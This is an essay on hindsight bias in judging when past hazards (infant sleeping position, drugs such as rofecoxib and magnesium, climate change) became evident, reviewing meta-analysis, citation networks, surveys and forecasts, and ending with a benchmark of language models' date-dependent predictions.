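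Hindsight may also affect how confidently people judge the next hazard. Roese and Vohs cite a horse-race betting experiment in which researchers encouraged participants to show hindsight bias, and those participants became more confident and more willing to make similar bets. But in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, Silverstein (2025) wrote that he knew of no empirical evidence that hindsight bias raises confidence in later judgments, and set out to test whether it does. The idea that histories of past disasters make readers overconfident about present ones is therefore still mostly conjecture.

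Evidence of hindsight bias in groups is a poor guide to whether any one person's judgment was biased. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein, 2016) gives the example of an Italian court that in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn of the earthquake that killed 300 people in L'Aquila. An appeal court later cleared the scientists. It is reasonable to suspect hindsight bias in the first ruling, but no second court heard the same evidence without knowing about the earthquake.

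In Fischhoff's first experiment, slightly over 70% of the students who believed an outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability than the foresight group's average. If the foresight estimates were spread evenly around that average, about half of the foresight group also gave estimates above it. A high estimate was then only about 1.4 times as common among people who knew the outcome, which is weak evidence that any particular person was biased. It is similarly hard to tell whether hindsight has biased a historian who says that the danger was clear by 1930. To show that the date is too early, a critic needs evidence about the hazard itself, from the old data or from what people wrote before they knew the outcome.

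## Recalculating the date from old data

Cumulative meta-analysis dates decisive evidence by combining the results of old studies, so nobody has to imagine how those studies looked at the time. Its appeal is that the calculation gives the same answer whether or not the analyst knows what was later learned about the hazard. Hindsight can still influence the choices an analyst makes before calculating, such as which studies to include and which groups to compare.

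### How the method works

The analyst first chooses the exposure, the harm, and the comparison group. They then search for every study that meets stated criteria, put the studies in order of publication, and record each study's estimate of the effect and a measure of its precision. They pool the first two studies, then add the others one at a time. At each step they calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fits the data so far. The date is the year in which that interval first excludes "no effect".

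In research on infant deaths, the estimate is usually an odds ratio. Suppose that, of 100 babies who died, 40 slept on their fronts and 60 on their backs. Their odds of front sleeping are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If 20 of 100 living babies slept on their fronts and 80 on their backs, their odds are 0.25. The odds ratio is 0.67 divided by 0.25, or about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. Because infant deaths are rare, a ratio of 2.7 means that front sleepers died at about 2.7 times the rate of back sleepers.

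Analysts pool the logarithms of the odds ratios, because a doubling and a halving are then equally far from no effect. Let yᵢ be the logarithm from study i, vᵢ the square of its standard error, and τ² the extent to which the true effect varies between studies. After k studies, with each sum running from the first study to the k-th,

pooled estimate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

standard error = 1 / √(Σ wᵢ)

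The pooled result is statistically significant at the 5% level when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Precise studies get more weight, and when results differ widely between studies, the between-study variance (τ²) is large and the confidence interval is wide.

### Two dates for infant sleeping position

Gilbert and colleagues screened 2,897 abstracts and kept 40 studies that compared babies who had died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) with healthy babies from the same community. All 40 gave figures for front sleeping, but only 24 reported the back and side positions separately.

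The 1970 date, for front against back sleeping, is based on two studies. Gilbert and colleagues give their pooled odds ratio as 2.93, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 7.47. The data were therefore consistent with anything from a 15% increase in the odds of death to a sevenfold one. The 1986 date, for front sleeping against all other positions, is based on five studies, with an odds ratio of 3.00 and a confidence interval from 1.69 to 5.31. The two estimates are almost the same, but the later one is much more precise.

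The intervals can also be used to estimate how much each result should have changed a contemporary's belief that the hazard was real. The 1970 result lies about 2.3 standard errors from no effect. Such data are at most 13 times as probable under the best-fitting odds ratio as under no effect, so a contemporary who began with a probability of 2% could have reached about 20%. The 1986 result lies about 3.8 standard errors from no effect, and its likelihood ratio of at most about 1,200 could have raised 2% to 96%. Both ratios are upper limits because they use the odds ratio that fits the data best and assume that the studies were free of bias. For someone who began at 2%, the 1970 evidence could have met an action threshold of 10% but not 50%, while the 1986 evidence could have met any threshold up to about 96%.

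Doctors at the time thought that back sleeping carried a serious risk, which may justify a threshold as high as 10%. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the back position in the 1955 edition of his childcare manual but switched to the front position in 1956, arguing that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit. Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence for this belief, but someone who held it would still have wanted more than a weak statistical signal before changing the advice.

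To see what parents were told, the same researchers collected 83 books and pamphlets on infant care available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. Many of those published from 1954 to 1988 recommended front sleeping, but no later ones did. The first to advise against it appeared in 1992, and the texts consistently favoured the back position only from 1995. The person who classified each extract saw the book's title but not its year of publication. Other historians of hazards could use this simple guard against hindsight bias.

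The researchers could not shield their choice of comparison from hindsight in the same way. They had a good reason to compare front sleepers with back sleepers alone, because if side sleeping is also harmful, grouping side sleepers with back sleepers makes front sleeping look safer than it is. But the evidence against side sleeping came mostly from the 1990s. In 1970 the rival theory was suffocation, which was a reason to compare babies who lay face down with all the others, and many childcare books treated back and side as equally acceptable. An analyst in 1970 could reasonably have chosen either comparison, but comparing front sleepers with all others would not have given a significant result for another 16 years.

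The 1970 interval also relied on later data. Gilbert and colleagues used the variation among all the studies, including those from the 1990s, to calculate the interval at every step. Because the full set of studies disagreed a great deal, this probably widened the early interval, so it is not a reason to think that 1970 is too early.

### What the first investigators concluded

The date of 1970 would be more damaging to the medical profession if the investigators had warned against front sleeping. According to Fama, a critic of the campaigns for back sleeping, they did not. In *How Strong is the Link Between Sleep Position and SIDS?*, she lists the four earliest studies to consider sleeping position, from 1965, 1970, 1972 and 1984, and writes that none drew a conclusion about it. She supports this by quoting only the 1984 study, by a Belgian team, and extends its words to the other three.

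The 1965 study was by Carpenter and Shaddick. Its title lists infection, suffocation and bottle-feeding as possible causes of cot death, but not sleeping position. The Lullaby Trust quotes them as reporting that infants who died were "less likely to have been placed supine" (on their backs). This doesn't contradict Fama outright, since researchers can report a difference without concluding that it is a cause, but her summary is too dismissive because they had noticed the pattern on which the later calculation depends.

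The comparison of sleeping positions also called for caution, because coroners recorded the position in which the dead babies were found, while health visitors recorded the usual position of the living ones. Carpenter and Shaddick noted, in a passage that Fama quotes, that movements during death might change a baby's position. The comparison could therefore have shown a difference even if front sleeping was harmless.

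Froggatt, who ran the 1970 study in Northern Ireland, openly doubted his result. Gilbert and colleagues explain that it was significant when he used the babies' usual position but not the position in which they were found. The pooled figure for 1970 combines the found position from one study with the usual position from the other. This follows a sensible rule that the analysts set for all 40 studies, but someone at the time who insisted on using the same measure for both studies might have got a different answer.

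A reader in the early 1970s would also have seen a reassuring report that is not included in the pooled figures. In 1972 Bergman and colleagues reported that 85% of the SIDS victims in a large American study had been found on their fronts, and said the proportion was similar in the wider community. They gave no figures for living babies, so Gilbert and colleagues rightly left the study out of their calculation, but think it may have deterred research. No study of the effect of sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986.

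A list of early warnings can also leave out reassuring findings. Gilbert and colleagues cite a 1950 paper by the Australian doctor Bowden among reports that corroborated the warning of 1944. Time's *Death in the Crib*, a news report on Bowden's work, said he had found no clear connection between sleeping position and sudden death. His data may have supported the warning, but a parent or doctor who learned of them from the magazine would have concluded that they did not.

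### Why the early evidence was weaker than it now looks

Modern readers know that front sleeping greatly increases a baby's risk of sudden death. The Lullaby Trust cites a 2004 study of 20 European regions in which babies placed on their fronts had 13 times the risk of those placed on their backs. The early studies showed a weaker association. Gilbert and colleagues found a pooled odds ratio of 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later studies.

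They attribute the gap mainly to who follows health advice. While doctors recommended front sleeping, the families who followed the advice tended to be better off and at lower risk of SIDS for other reasons, which hid part of the harm. After the advice was reversed, the families who still put babies to sleep on their fronts tended to be at higher risk, which made the harm look larger than it was. An analyst who reads a 1970 paper with the later figure in mind will therefore assign it too high a likelihood ratio. In this case, the cause and approximate size of the error are known.

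Another weakness of case-control studies is that parents describe the sleeping position after the death. Fama argues that this makes the whole literature unreliable. Researchers in Tasmania avoided the problem by following 3,110 high-risk babies from birth and asking about sleeping position within weeks. *Prospective cohort study of prone sleeping position and sudden infant death syndrome* (1991) reported their result, an odds ratio of 4.47 for front sleeping. The interval was wide, from 1.30 to 15.43, because they had information on position for only 15 babies who died. Faulty memory is even harder to blame for the fall in deaths after the campaigns, which reached 50% to 70% in many countries. Gilbert and colleagues call this fall the strongest evidence of harm to date.

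That evidence existed only because governments had changed the advice. In the Netherlands, a paediatrician's lecture in 1987 drew wide attention, and the share of babies sleeping on their fronts fell from about half to 19% within a year. Högberg and Bergström (1997), in *Läkarråd ökade risken för plötslig spädbarnsdöd* (roughly, "Doctors' advice raised the risk of sudden infant death"), report that SIDS cases fell by 40%. A health ministry that waited for evidence of this quality could have got it only after advice had changed.

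Other writers who know the same literature choose later dates. *Advice on babies' sleeping position*, a Testing Treatments web page on harmful medical advice, places the clear evidence in the 1980s. *Assessing the Changing Risk Factors Associated with Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* (Blair, 1998) dates the discovery of a strong association to 1990, when researchers in the English county of Avon published a large study. In Bristol Health Partners' *The accidental epidemiologist*, one member of the Avon team remembers the Australian paediatrician Susan Beal as an "outspoken advocate of the opinion" that front sleeping was dangerous. Ruth Gilbert, who later calculated the 1970 date, was a trainee on that team when its study began in 1987.

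Part of the disagreement comes from counting studies instead of pooling them. Högberg and Bergström note that seven of 13 case-control studies from 1958 to 1987 showed a significant risk from front sleeping. These results favor a real risk, even though seven out of 13 might look like a draw. If front sleeping had been harmless, chance would have produced fewer than one significant result on average, whereas seven is what one would expect if the risk was real and each study had about an even chance of detecting it. *Suffocated prone* (Högberg and Bergström, 2000) describes the slow acceptance of the link as a sign of how little influence epidemiology has in health care. That explanation may be right for the late 1980s, but before 1986 there was less evidence to accept. There were only two studies, which nobody had combined, and their investigators did not press the point.

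Gilbert and colleagues also argue, more modestly, that even if a review in the early 1970s had not been enough to change the advice, it should have prompted researchers to publish further studies sooner. Their figures support this claim well.

### Streptokinase and rofecoxib

Gilbert and colleagues took their method from Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), who applied it to 15 treatments and preventive measures in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*. Their main example was intravenous streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug tested on heart attack patients in 33 trials between 1959 and 1988. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled odds ratio for death was 0.74 (confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). The other 25 trials enrolled 34,542 patients and hardly changed the estimate. Most textbooks and reviews did not recommend such drugs for routine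 use until after a very large Italian trial in 1986.

These were randomised trials, so the streptokinase date isn't affected by who chooses to follow advice. It still relies partly on hindsight, because Lau and colleagues describe the benefit as consistent from 1973, and a doctor in 1973 could not have known that the next 25 trials would not overturn it. Many cardiologists also doubted that clots caused heart attacks, and thought they might form afterwards. That changed after 1980, when Marcus DeWood and colleagues took X-ray images of patients' arteries within four hours of the first symptoms and found a complete blockage in 87%. Before then, a doctor could have accepted the pooled result and still given the treatment a low probability of working, because its prior probability was low.

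In September 2004, the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) pooled 18 randomised trials in chronological order and found that the risk of a heart attack was already significantly raised by the end of 2000. By then, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The paper concluded that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

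Merck argued that the early figures reflected a protective effect of naproxen, the older painkiller compared with rofecoxib in the largest trial. Konstam and colleagues, several of them Merck employees, published their own pooled analysis in 2001. They counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular causes together and found a relative risk of 1.69 against naproxen but 0.84 against placebo, which suggested no harm from rofecoxib itself. The two teams had pooled overlapping trials, but they used different outcomes and comparisons and reached opposite conclusions about the same period.

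Jüni and colleagues argued against the naproxen theory because naproxen lowered the risk of a heart attack by only about 14% in observational studies, far too little to explain the result. They also found little sign that the risk from rofecoxib depended on the comparison drug, though their data included only 52 heart attacks, too few for a sensitive test. Ross and colleagues (2009) provided better evidence from Merck's placebo-controlled trials, using data obtained through litigation. The excess risk in those trials was of borderline significance in June 2001 and clearer by April 2002. Excluding the naproxen trials therefore makes the date a year or two later, but still more than two years before the withdrawal.

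### Magnesium, where the early result was wrong

All these early results proved correct, which is partly why analysts chose to study them. The same calculation for intravenous magnesium, given for heart attacks, produced an early result that later evidence contradicted. In 1991 Teo and colleagues pooled seven small randomised trials of the treatment. In the magnesium groups, 25 of 657 patients died, compared with 53 of 644 in the control groups, a 55% reduction in the odds of death. A British trial with 2,316 patients reported a smaller but still significant benefit in 1992. A 1993 editorial called the treatment effective, safe, simple and inexpensive.

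In the ISIS-4 trial of 58,050 patients, published in 1995, the death rate within five weeks was 7.64% with magnesium and 7.24% without it. Supporters of magnesium objected that many patients had received it too late, after their blocked arteries had reopened. In the MAGIC trial, published in 2002, high-risk patients received it early, and the death rates were 15.3% with magnesium and 15.2% with placebo. The most likely explanation for the early promise is that small trials with disappointing results went unpublished, so the pooled figure combined trials in which magnesium had looked effective by chance.

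| Pooled result | Date | Odds ratio or relative risk | Standard errors from no effect | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front against back sleeping | 1970 | 2.93 | 2.3 | Confirmed it |
| Rofecoxib and heart attacks | 2000 | 2.30 | 2.6 | Confirmed it |
| Streptokinase and death | 1973 | 0.74 | 2.7 | Confirmed it |
| Magnesium and death | 1991 | 0.44 | 3.3 | Contradicted it |
| Front against all other positions | 1986 | 3.00 | 3.8 | Confirmed it |

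The mistaken result for magnesium was more statistically significant than three of the four results that held up. A doctor in 1991 could not have told from significance alone which treatments would hold up in a large trial. If significance is enough to make the 1970 result for sleeping position decisive, then the 1991 result for magnesium was decisive too.

### Testing after every study

The 5% false-positive rate of a conventional test holds only if researchers run the test once. Cumulative meta-analysis repeats the test whenever a new study appears. The chance of at least one false positive grows with each repeat, though more slowly than it would with independent tests, because each test includes the earlier data. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that if there is no effect and the batches of data are equal in size, the chance of at least one significant result is about 8%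 after two tests, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty.

The same problem makes dates too early when the hazard is real. Pooled estimates vary around the true value while the data are few, and the analyst records the date when one first becomes significant, which is most likely to happen when chance has raised the estimate. This distortion is small for sleeping position, because the result became significant at only the second test. It matters more for streptokinase, where the result became significant at the eighth test, in 1973.

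Trial sequential analysis corrects for repeated testing. Wetterslev, Thorlund and colleagues described it in 2008, adapting rules that statisticians use to decide whether to stop a single trial early. The analyst first calculates how many patients a single adequate trial would need, and increases the number if the studies disagree. They then require a far more extreme result while the data are few, and relax the requirement as the total approaches that number. With five equally spaced tests, a common version of the rule gives these limits:

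| Share of the required patients | Standard errors needed for significance |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9 |
| 40% | 3.4 |
| 60% | 2.7 |
| 80% | 2.3 |
| 100% | 2.0 |

For magnesium, an analyst who wants a 90% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in a death rate of 8.2% needs about 10,700 patients. The seven trials of 1991 had 1,301, or 12% of that number, and at that stage the rule requires a result of about 6.3 standard errors. The actual result was 3.3, so the analyst would rightly have asked for more trials.

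The correction depends heavily on the size of effect the analyst thinks worth detecting. An analyst who accepted the reported halving of the death rate would have needed only about 1,200 patients and would have declared the matter settled in 1991. It is safer to choose a modest effect on medical grounds before looking at the results. By the limits in the table, the 1970 result for sleeping position would count as decisive only if those two studies already supplied about four-fifths of the required information.

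Starting with a realistic prior and requiring a probability of 95% protects well against false alarms from repeated testing, even without stricter limits. In the model of prior odds and likelihood ratios, moving from a probability of 2% to 95% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 931. If the hazard is not real, the chance of ever reaching that ratio is at most 1 in 931, however often anyone checks. Someone who acts at 10% needs a ratio of only 5.4, and may reach it for as many as 18% of harmless substances. These false alarms are expected with a low threshold, which already allows for them if the analyst has correctly estimated the losses from each kind of error.

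### Choosing the question afterwards

Neither remedy helps if the analyst chooses the question because of what was later found. Researchers on cot death in the 1960s and 1970s were considering infection, milk allergy, bottle-feeding, suffocation and other possible causes. One Belgian study from the late 1980s, which Fama describes, covered 65 items. If none of them had mattered, about three would still have passed a 5% test by chance. A researcher at the time who saw a significant result for sleeping position had to ask whether it was due to chance. An analyst in 2005 already knew that it was not, and had no reason to run the calculation for the other 64 items.

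Trial sequential analysis cannot correct for choosing the question in hindsight, because it counts only the tests that the analyst ran on the chosen question. It leaves out comparisons that nobody pursued and outcomes, such as stroke or death from any cause, that someone at the time might have preferred. If several versions of the question were reasonable, an analyst who reports only the one that became significant first will get an early date even though the arithmetic is correct.

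A fairer calculation would start by listing every cause that specialists suspected in, say, 1970, using reviews written by then. The analyst would run the same cumulative meta-analysis on each and count how many were significant. If sleeping position was the only one, contemporaries missed a clear signal. If it was one of six, and the other five later lost significance, the evidence justified further study and perhaps simple precautions. Blair pooled studies from before 1991 on several risk factors, including sleeping position, overheating, bed-sharing and smoking, which shows that such comparisons are feasible. No one seems to have published a year-by-year version.

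The analyst can also report every reasonable date instead of choosing one. For sleeping position, the analyst would give both 1970 and 1986, with the comparison that produces each. For rofecoxib, the dates would be the end of 2000 if all comparison drugs are included, and 2001 or 2002 if only placebo is.

### When humans could have detected their effect on the climate

Unlike cumulative meta-analysis, which uses real studies, *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) is based on hypothetical measurements that nobody could have made at the time. Santer and colleagues estimated that scientists could have detected human influence on atmospheric temperature by about 1885 if they had been monitoring the whole planet since 1860 with instruments as accurate as those on modern satellites.

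The researchers first used climate models to simulate temperatures at different heights in the atmosphere since the nineteenth century. Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere, the layer above it, because the extra gas there radiates more heat to space. This pattern is a recognisable fingerprint of human influence. The researchers measured how strongly it appeared in the simulated temperatures over time, and compared it with the natural variation in simulations without human influence. They counted human influence as detected once the pattern was too strong for natural variation to plausibly explain.

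The date is early because temperatures in the stratosphere vary little from natural causes over long periods, apart from brief warming after large volcanic eruptions. Even a small cooling trend therefore stands out, such as the one caused by a rise in carbon dioxide of only about 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899. Near the ground, where people kept thermometers, natural variation would have hidden the human effect for much longer.

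The year 1885 is therefore the date by which human activity had changed the stratosphere by more than natural variation was likely to, not a date at which anyone had evidence of the change or could have gathered it. The date depends on the models being right about both the cooling and the natural variation in a period with no measurements at that height to check them against. Svante Arrhenius did not publish his estimate of how much carbon dioxide warms the Earth until 1896. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald predicted a warmer surface and a cooler stratosphere in 1967, and satellites began to monitor temperatures at these heights only in the late 1970s. A scientist in 1885 would have lacked the instruments and computer models, and would have had no reason to look for stratospheric cooling as a sign of surface warming.

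Detecting an influence also does not show that it is dangerous. Scientists who detected a cooling of the stratosphere in 1885 would have learned that burning coal was altering the atmosphere, but not how much the surface would warm or whom the warming would hurt. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Santer was a lead author of the chapter behind that finding. The gap between 1885 and 1995 is 110 years, but for most of that time no institution had measurements of the fingerprint to respond to.

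The same kind of calculation is more useful for a future hazard, because it can show how long a proposed monitoring system would take to detect a given effect. In the simulated climate, a perfect system took about 25 years. Planners who learn that their own system would take that long can look for a place to measure with less background variation, or decide how much to do before the result arrives.

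## What contemporaries wrote, believed and predicted

Recalculating old data can show what the evidence supported, but not how people interpreted it at the time. For that, an analyst needs records that people made before they knew the outcome, such as scientific papers, their citations, survey answers and forecasts. Knowing the outcome can still affect which records the analyst chooses and how the analyst reads them.

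### Dating consensus from citations

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, the sociologists Shwed and Bearman (2010) tried to date scientific agreement from citation patterns, without reading the papers. The analyst chooses a question, such as whether smoking causes cancer, and searches a database for papers on it. A computer program then looks for the grouping of papers that keeps the most citations inside the groups, compared with what chance would produce. Scientists mostly cite papers they agree with, so Shwed and Bearman took sharply separated groups as a sign of dispute.

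The measure of separation is modularity:

modularity = share of citations that stay within groups − share that would do so by chance

Suppose a literature contains 100 citations and splits into two equal camps. If papers cited one another at random, about 50 citations would stay within a camp. If 90 do, modularity is 0.90 − 0.50, or 0.40. If only 60 in every 100 do a decade later, modularity has fallen to 0.10, and the analyst concludes that the camps have largely merged. The analyst repeats the calculation for successive periods and looks for a lasting fall, allowing for modularity's tendency to rise as a network grows.

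Literatures with more than two groups can score higher. In research on the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, modularity fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* interprets this as a sign that the subject had settled down, and notes that a standard handbook and an influential textbook appeared around the same time. Such outside evidence is a useful check because the score alone does not show why the groups merged.

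The method gave different histories for climate change, smoking and coffee. Climate research followed what Shwed and Bearman call a spiral, in which scientists answer one question and quickly move on to new ones. *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history of science*, published in The Conversation, says that scientists had settled the main question, whether humans were causing the change, by the early 1990s and then turned to narrower ones, such as how clouds behave. It also cites a separate analysis of climate papers from 1991 to 2011 that found a strong consensus at the start of that period. This only partly supports the date, because an analysis that begins in 1991 cannot show whether the consensus already existed in 1985.

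Smoking researchers in the 1950s returned to the same questions in cycles. The Conversation reports that the published debate grew and subsided for decades before consensus formed, so the method gives no single year. On coffee, the abstract of the project's research grant, listed on Grantome, describes scientists as accepting "with no contestation" that it does not cause cancer. This is surprising because the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed coffee as a possible cause of bladder cancer in 1991 and did not withdraw the classification until 2016. Citations can therefore suggest agreement in a literature while an official body still has doubts.

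The smoking result also depends on who paid for the research. According to The Conversation, tobacco companies prolonged the debate by funding biased studies that were good enough to publish. A citation network cannot separate doubts that a company paid for from doubts that scientists would have had anyway. It can show when the published argument died down, which may be long after the evidence became decisive. But industry money did not always have the intended effect. Shwed (2015), in *Robust Science*, applied similar methods to the 1970s and found that a joint project between scientists and tobacco companies to develop a less harmful cigarette led researchers towards discovering the dangers of passive smoking.

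### What a citation can hide

Scientists also cite papers to attack them, so two sides in a fierce argument can look as if they agree because they keep citing each other. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, extended the calculation to treat hostile citations as negative links, and found that even a small proportion of them significantly changed the groups. In the example above, suppose that 40 of the 100 citations cross between the camps and that 30 of those are attacks. The standard calculation gives a modularity of 0.10, which looks like near-agreement. Without the attacks, 60 of the remaining 70 citations stay within a camp, and modularity is about 0.36.

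Bruggeman and colleagues also argued that the groups may be specialised subfields instead of rival camps, and that scientists who do not cite each other need not disagree. A surgeon and a chemist who both work on lung cancer may have no reason to read the same papers. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two HIV/AIDS journals, gives some support to this objection. It linked papers that cited the same sources and found that modularity generally rose between 1988 and 2008, when researchers discovered effective treatments. Growing specialisation seems a more likely explanation than growing dispute. Modularity then fell sharply when the journals began labelling articles by discipline, a change that could not have settled a scientific dispute.

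In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman (2012) replied that their critics had misunderstood the role of the groups in the method. They also objected that an expert would have to decide which citations were hostile, and that this would make an unbiased result, the purpose of the method, impossible.

The problem raised in the reply is real, because anyone who now classifies a citation from 1955 probably knows which side won. But leaving out the distinction can also give a wrong date. One compromise would be to remove the names, the year and any mention of the substance from each sentence before the classifiers see it, much as Gilbert and colleagues hid the publication dates of childcare books. Other indirect measures of agreement have met similar objections. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* describes how Hargens inferred in 1988 that consensus was weaker in fields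 whose journals rejected more papers, and how Cole, Simon and Cole answered that other variables accounted for the difference.

As with cumulative meta-analysis, neither side's version removes hindsight from the choice of topic. An analyst who searches only for smoking and cancer leaves out the papers on air pollution, road tar and influenza that a researcher in 1950 might also have collected. Shwed and Bearman began with questions that scientists now regard as settled, but also applied the method to two still contested in 2010, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism. Open questions make a fairer test because nobody can choose which papers to include to suit a known result.

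### Counting papers by what they predicted

An analyst can read the papers and count how many took each position. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) did this in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* to check a popular claim that climate scientists in the 1970s expected an ice age. They searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal *Nature* and the journal library JSTOR for papers from 1965 to 1979, using terms such as "global warming" and "global cooling". They then followed up references in those papers and in histories of the subject. This made the list more complete, but repeating the search would not reproduce it exactly.

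"The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus" found 44 papers that pointed to warming, 7 that pointed to cooling and 20 that were neutral. Grouping these papers into five-year periods shows how the balance changed.

| Period | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1969 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1970–1974 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 1975–1979 | 2 | 10 | 31 |

There was no consensus on cooling in any of these periods. Peterson and colleagues write that warming dominated the literature even then, but this is much clearer after 1975. In the early 1970s, warming papers made up 10 of 24, so an informed reader could reasonably have thought the question open.

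A paper could also count as a warming or cooling paper without predicting the actual temperature. Scientists generally accepted that both carbon dioxide and aerosols, the fine particles in smoke and haze, were increasing, so a paper that estimated how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet counted as a warming paper, and one that estimated how much aerosols would cool it counted as a cooling paper. By present knowledge, only two papers, one in each category, got the direction of the effect they studied wrong. The count therefore partly reflects which pollutant scientists chose to study.

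Peterson and colleagues measured the papers' influence by counting their citations up to 1983. Warming papers received 2,043 and cooling papers 325, or 12% of the total. Nearly half of the 325 went to one 1971 paper, in which Rasool and Schneider suggested that a fourfold increase in aerosols could trigger an ice age. Critics soon found that it exaggerated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide, so some of its citations were probably criticisms. If so, the 12% figure overstates the cooling papers' influence.

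The count can change greatly with the question asked. Kenneth Richard, writing on the blog NoTricksZone, listed 285 papers as evidence of a consensus on cooling. *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth and the Tricks Some People Use* (Kirtley, 2018) explains that Richard covered 1960 to 1989 and included papers that described the fall in temperatures since the 1940s without saying that it would continue. Richard gave no search terms and added no warming papers. His list also included about a quarter of the papers that Peterson and colleagues had found, and classed them all as cooling. Kirtley writes as a defender of the earlier count, but these criticisms are serious and easy to check. Many scientists in the early 1970s did accept that the world had been cooling, without necessarily expecting an ice age.

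Quotations, like counts, can mislead. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board as saying that the present warm period should be ending and leading into the next glacial age. Peterson and colleagues restored the missing words, which put that glacial age some 20,000 years away. In the next sentence, the board said it was possible, "or even likely", that human interference had already put the climate on a different path. The quoted words were contemporary, but Schlesinger's selection misrepresented what the board believed.

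### Asking the experts at the time

Published papers may not reflect what most scientists thought. A survey can measure opinion directly if it is done during the controversy. The National Defense University conducted one such survey with the US Department of Agriculture and other bodies, and reported it in *Climate change to the year 2000* (1978). Officials had to plan for food supplies before scientists had settled whether the climate would warm or cool.

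According to Peterson and colleagues, 24 leading climatologists answered a survey in 1977, after a severe winter in the eastern United States. As a group, they tended to expect slight warming. Their answers are better evidence of expert opinion in 1977 than anything they could have recalled 20 years later, when warming was far more obvious. But 24 people are a small sample, and the organisers decided who counted as an expert. Expecting slight warming is also a much weaker view than believing that warming would be dangerous.

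The survey fits the count of papers well, but it does not fit a recollection published only eight years later. That 1985 article, which Richard cited, described a coming ice age as the "prevailing view" among scientists in the early 1970s. Both could be accurate, since opinion may have shifted before 1977, but few of the papers that Peterson and colleagues found from the early 1970s support the article's description.

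Further surveys of climate scientists followed in 1989 and 1990, leaving most of the 1980s uncovered. Most older hazards have no record comparable even to the 1977 survey. An analyst could date agreement on human-caused warming to the late 1970s from the papers or to the early 1990s from the citations, a difference of about 15 years, even though both dates rest on what contemporaries wrote.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

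The best protection against misremembering is a written forecast with a date, a probability and a clear description of the event. Without the original answers, Fischhoff and Beyth could not have shown that students misremembered their predictions about President Nixon's travels. If specialists had recorded each year how likely they thought it was that a substance was dangerous, an analyst could look up the year in which that probability passed the action threshold, instead of reconstructing the probability from priors and likelihood ratios.

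Even a complete series of forecasts would show only what contemporaries believed, and they may have accepted good evidence too slowly or bad evidence too quickly. To judge whether their probabilities were reasonable, the analyst needs forecasts for many suspected hazards, including those that proved harmless. Suppose specialists in 1970 gave each of 30 hazards a 20% probability of being real, and six later proved real. Their forecasts were accurate overall, because 20% of 30 is six. An analyst who looks only at those six would conclude that the specialists had badly underestimated the danger every time.

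Few records exist of how likely scientists thought it was that a past hazard was real, mainly because nobody asked them. They usually published estimates of an effect instead. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, a forecast conditional on the doubling. Other predictions were too vague to score. In 1965 advisers to President Johnson wrote that emissions by 2000 could cause "measurable and perhaps marked" changes in climate. Measurable changes did occur, but there is no way to tell what would have counted as marked, or how likely the advisers thought marked changes were.

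The geochemist Wallace Broecker made a more precise prediction in 1976, when he told *National Geographic* that if the natural cooling trend ended, warming could take average temperatures beyond the range of the previous thousand years by 2000. Readers could later check this, although he gave no probability. The same article quoted the climatologist Reid Bryson, who thought that cooling from aerosols was the critical factor. Historians could give different impressions of what the magazine's readers learned, depending on which man they quoted.

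People are also more likely to preserve and repeat forecasts that came true. A warning that leads to effective precautions may later look like a false alarm. Finally, there are no forecasts for hazards that nobody had imagined. Forecasters now publish probabilities on many open questions, including the risks of AI, so future historians will have better records.

### Language models as readers from the past

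There is no survey from 1935 to consult, but an analyst could use a language model to simulate a reader from that year. The analyst would give the model only the papers on a hazard that had appeared by 1935, ask how probable the hazard is, and repeat the exercise for each later year. The analyst could also run the model on the whole literature many times, leaving out different papers each time. However, an ordinary model has been trained on modern text, which includes the outcome.

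*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured how much this kind of knowledge affects a model's answers about past dates. The test used 258 monthly snapshots of American economic data from January 2005 to June 2026, each containing only figures public at the time. Jia gave them to 15 models from seven developers and asked for eight hypotheses about each month, each with a predicted direction. The main measure was the gap between the share of pessimistic predictions in 11 crisis months, such as those of late 2008, and the share in 36 calm months.

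Each snapshot came in four versions. One included the date and other details that identified the period, one included only the date, one had neither, and one had a false date 66 months from the true one. If a model's predictions depended only on the economic figures, the date would make no difference. In one of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 models, there was no clear gap between its predictions for crisis and calm months without a date, but adding the date to the same figures widened the gap by 19 percentage points.

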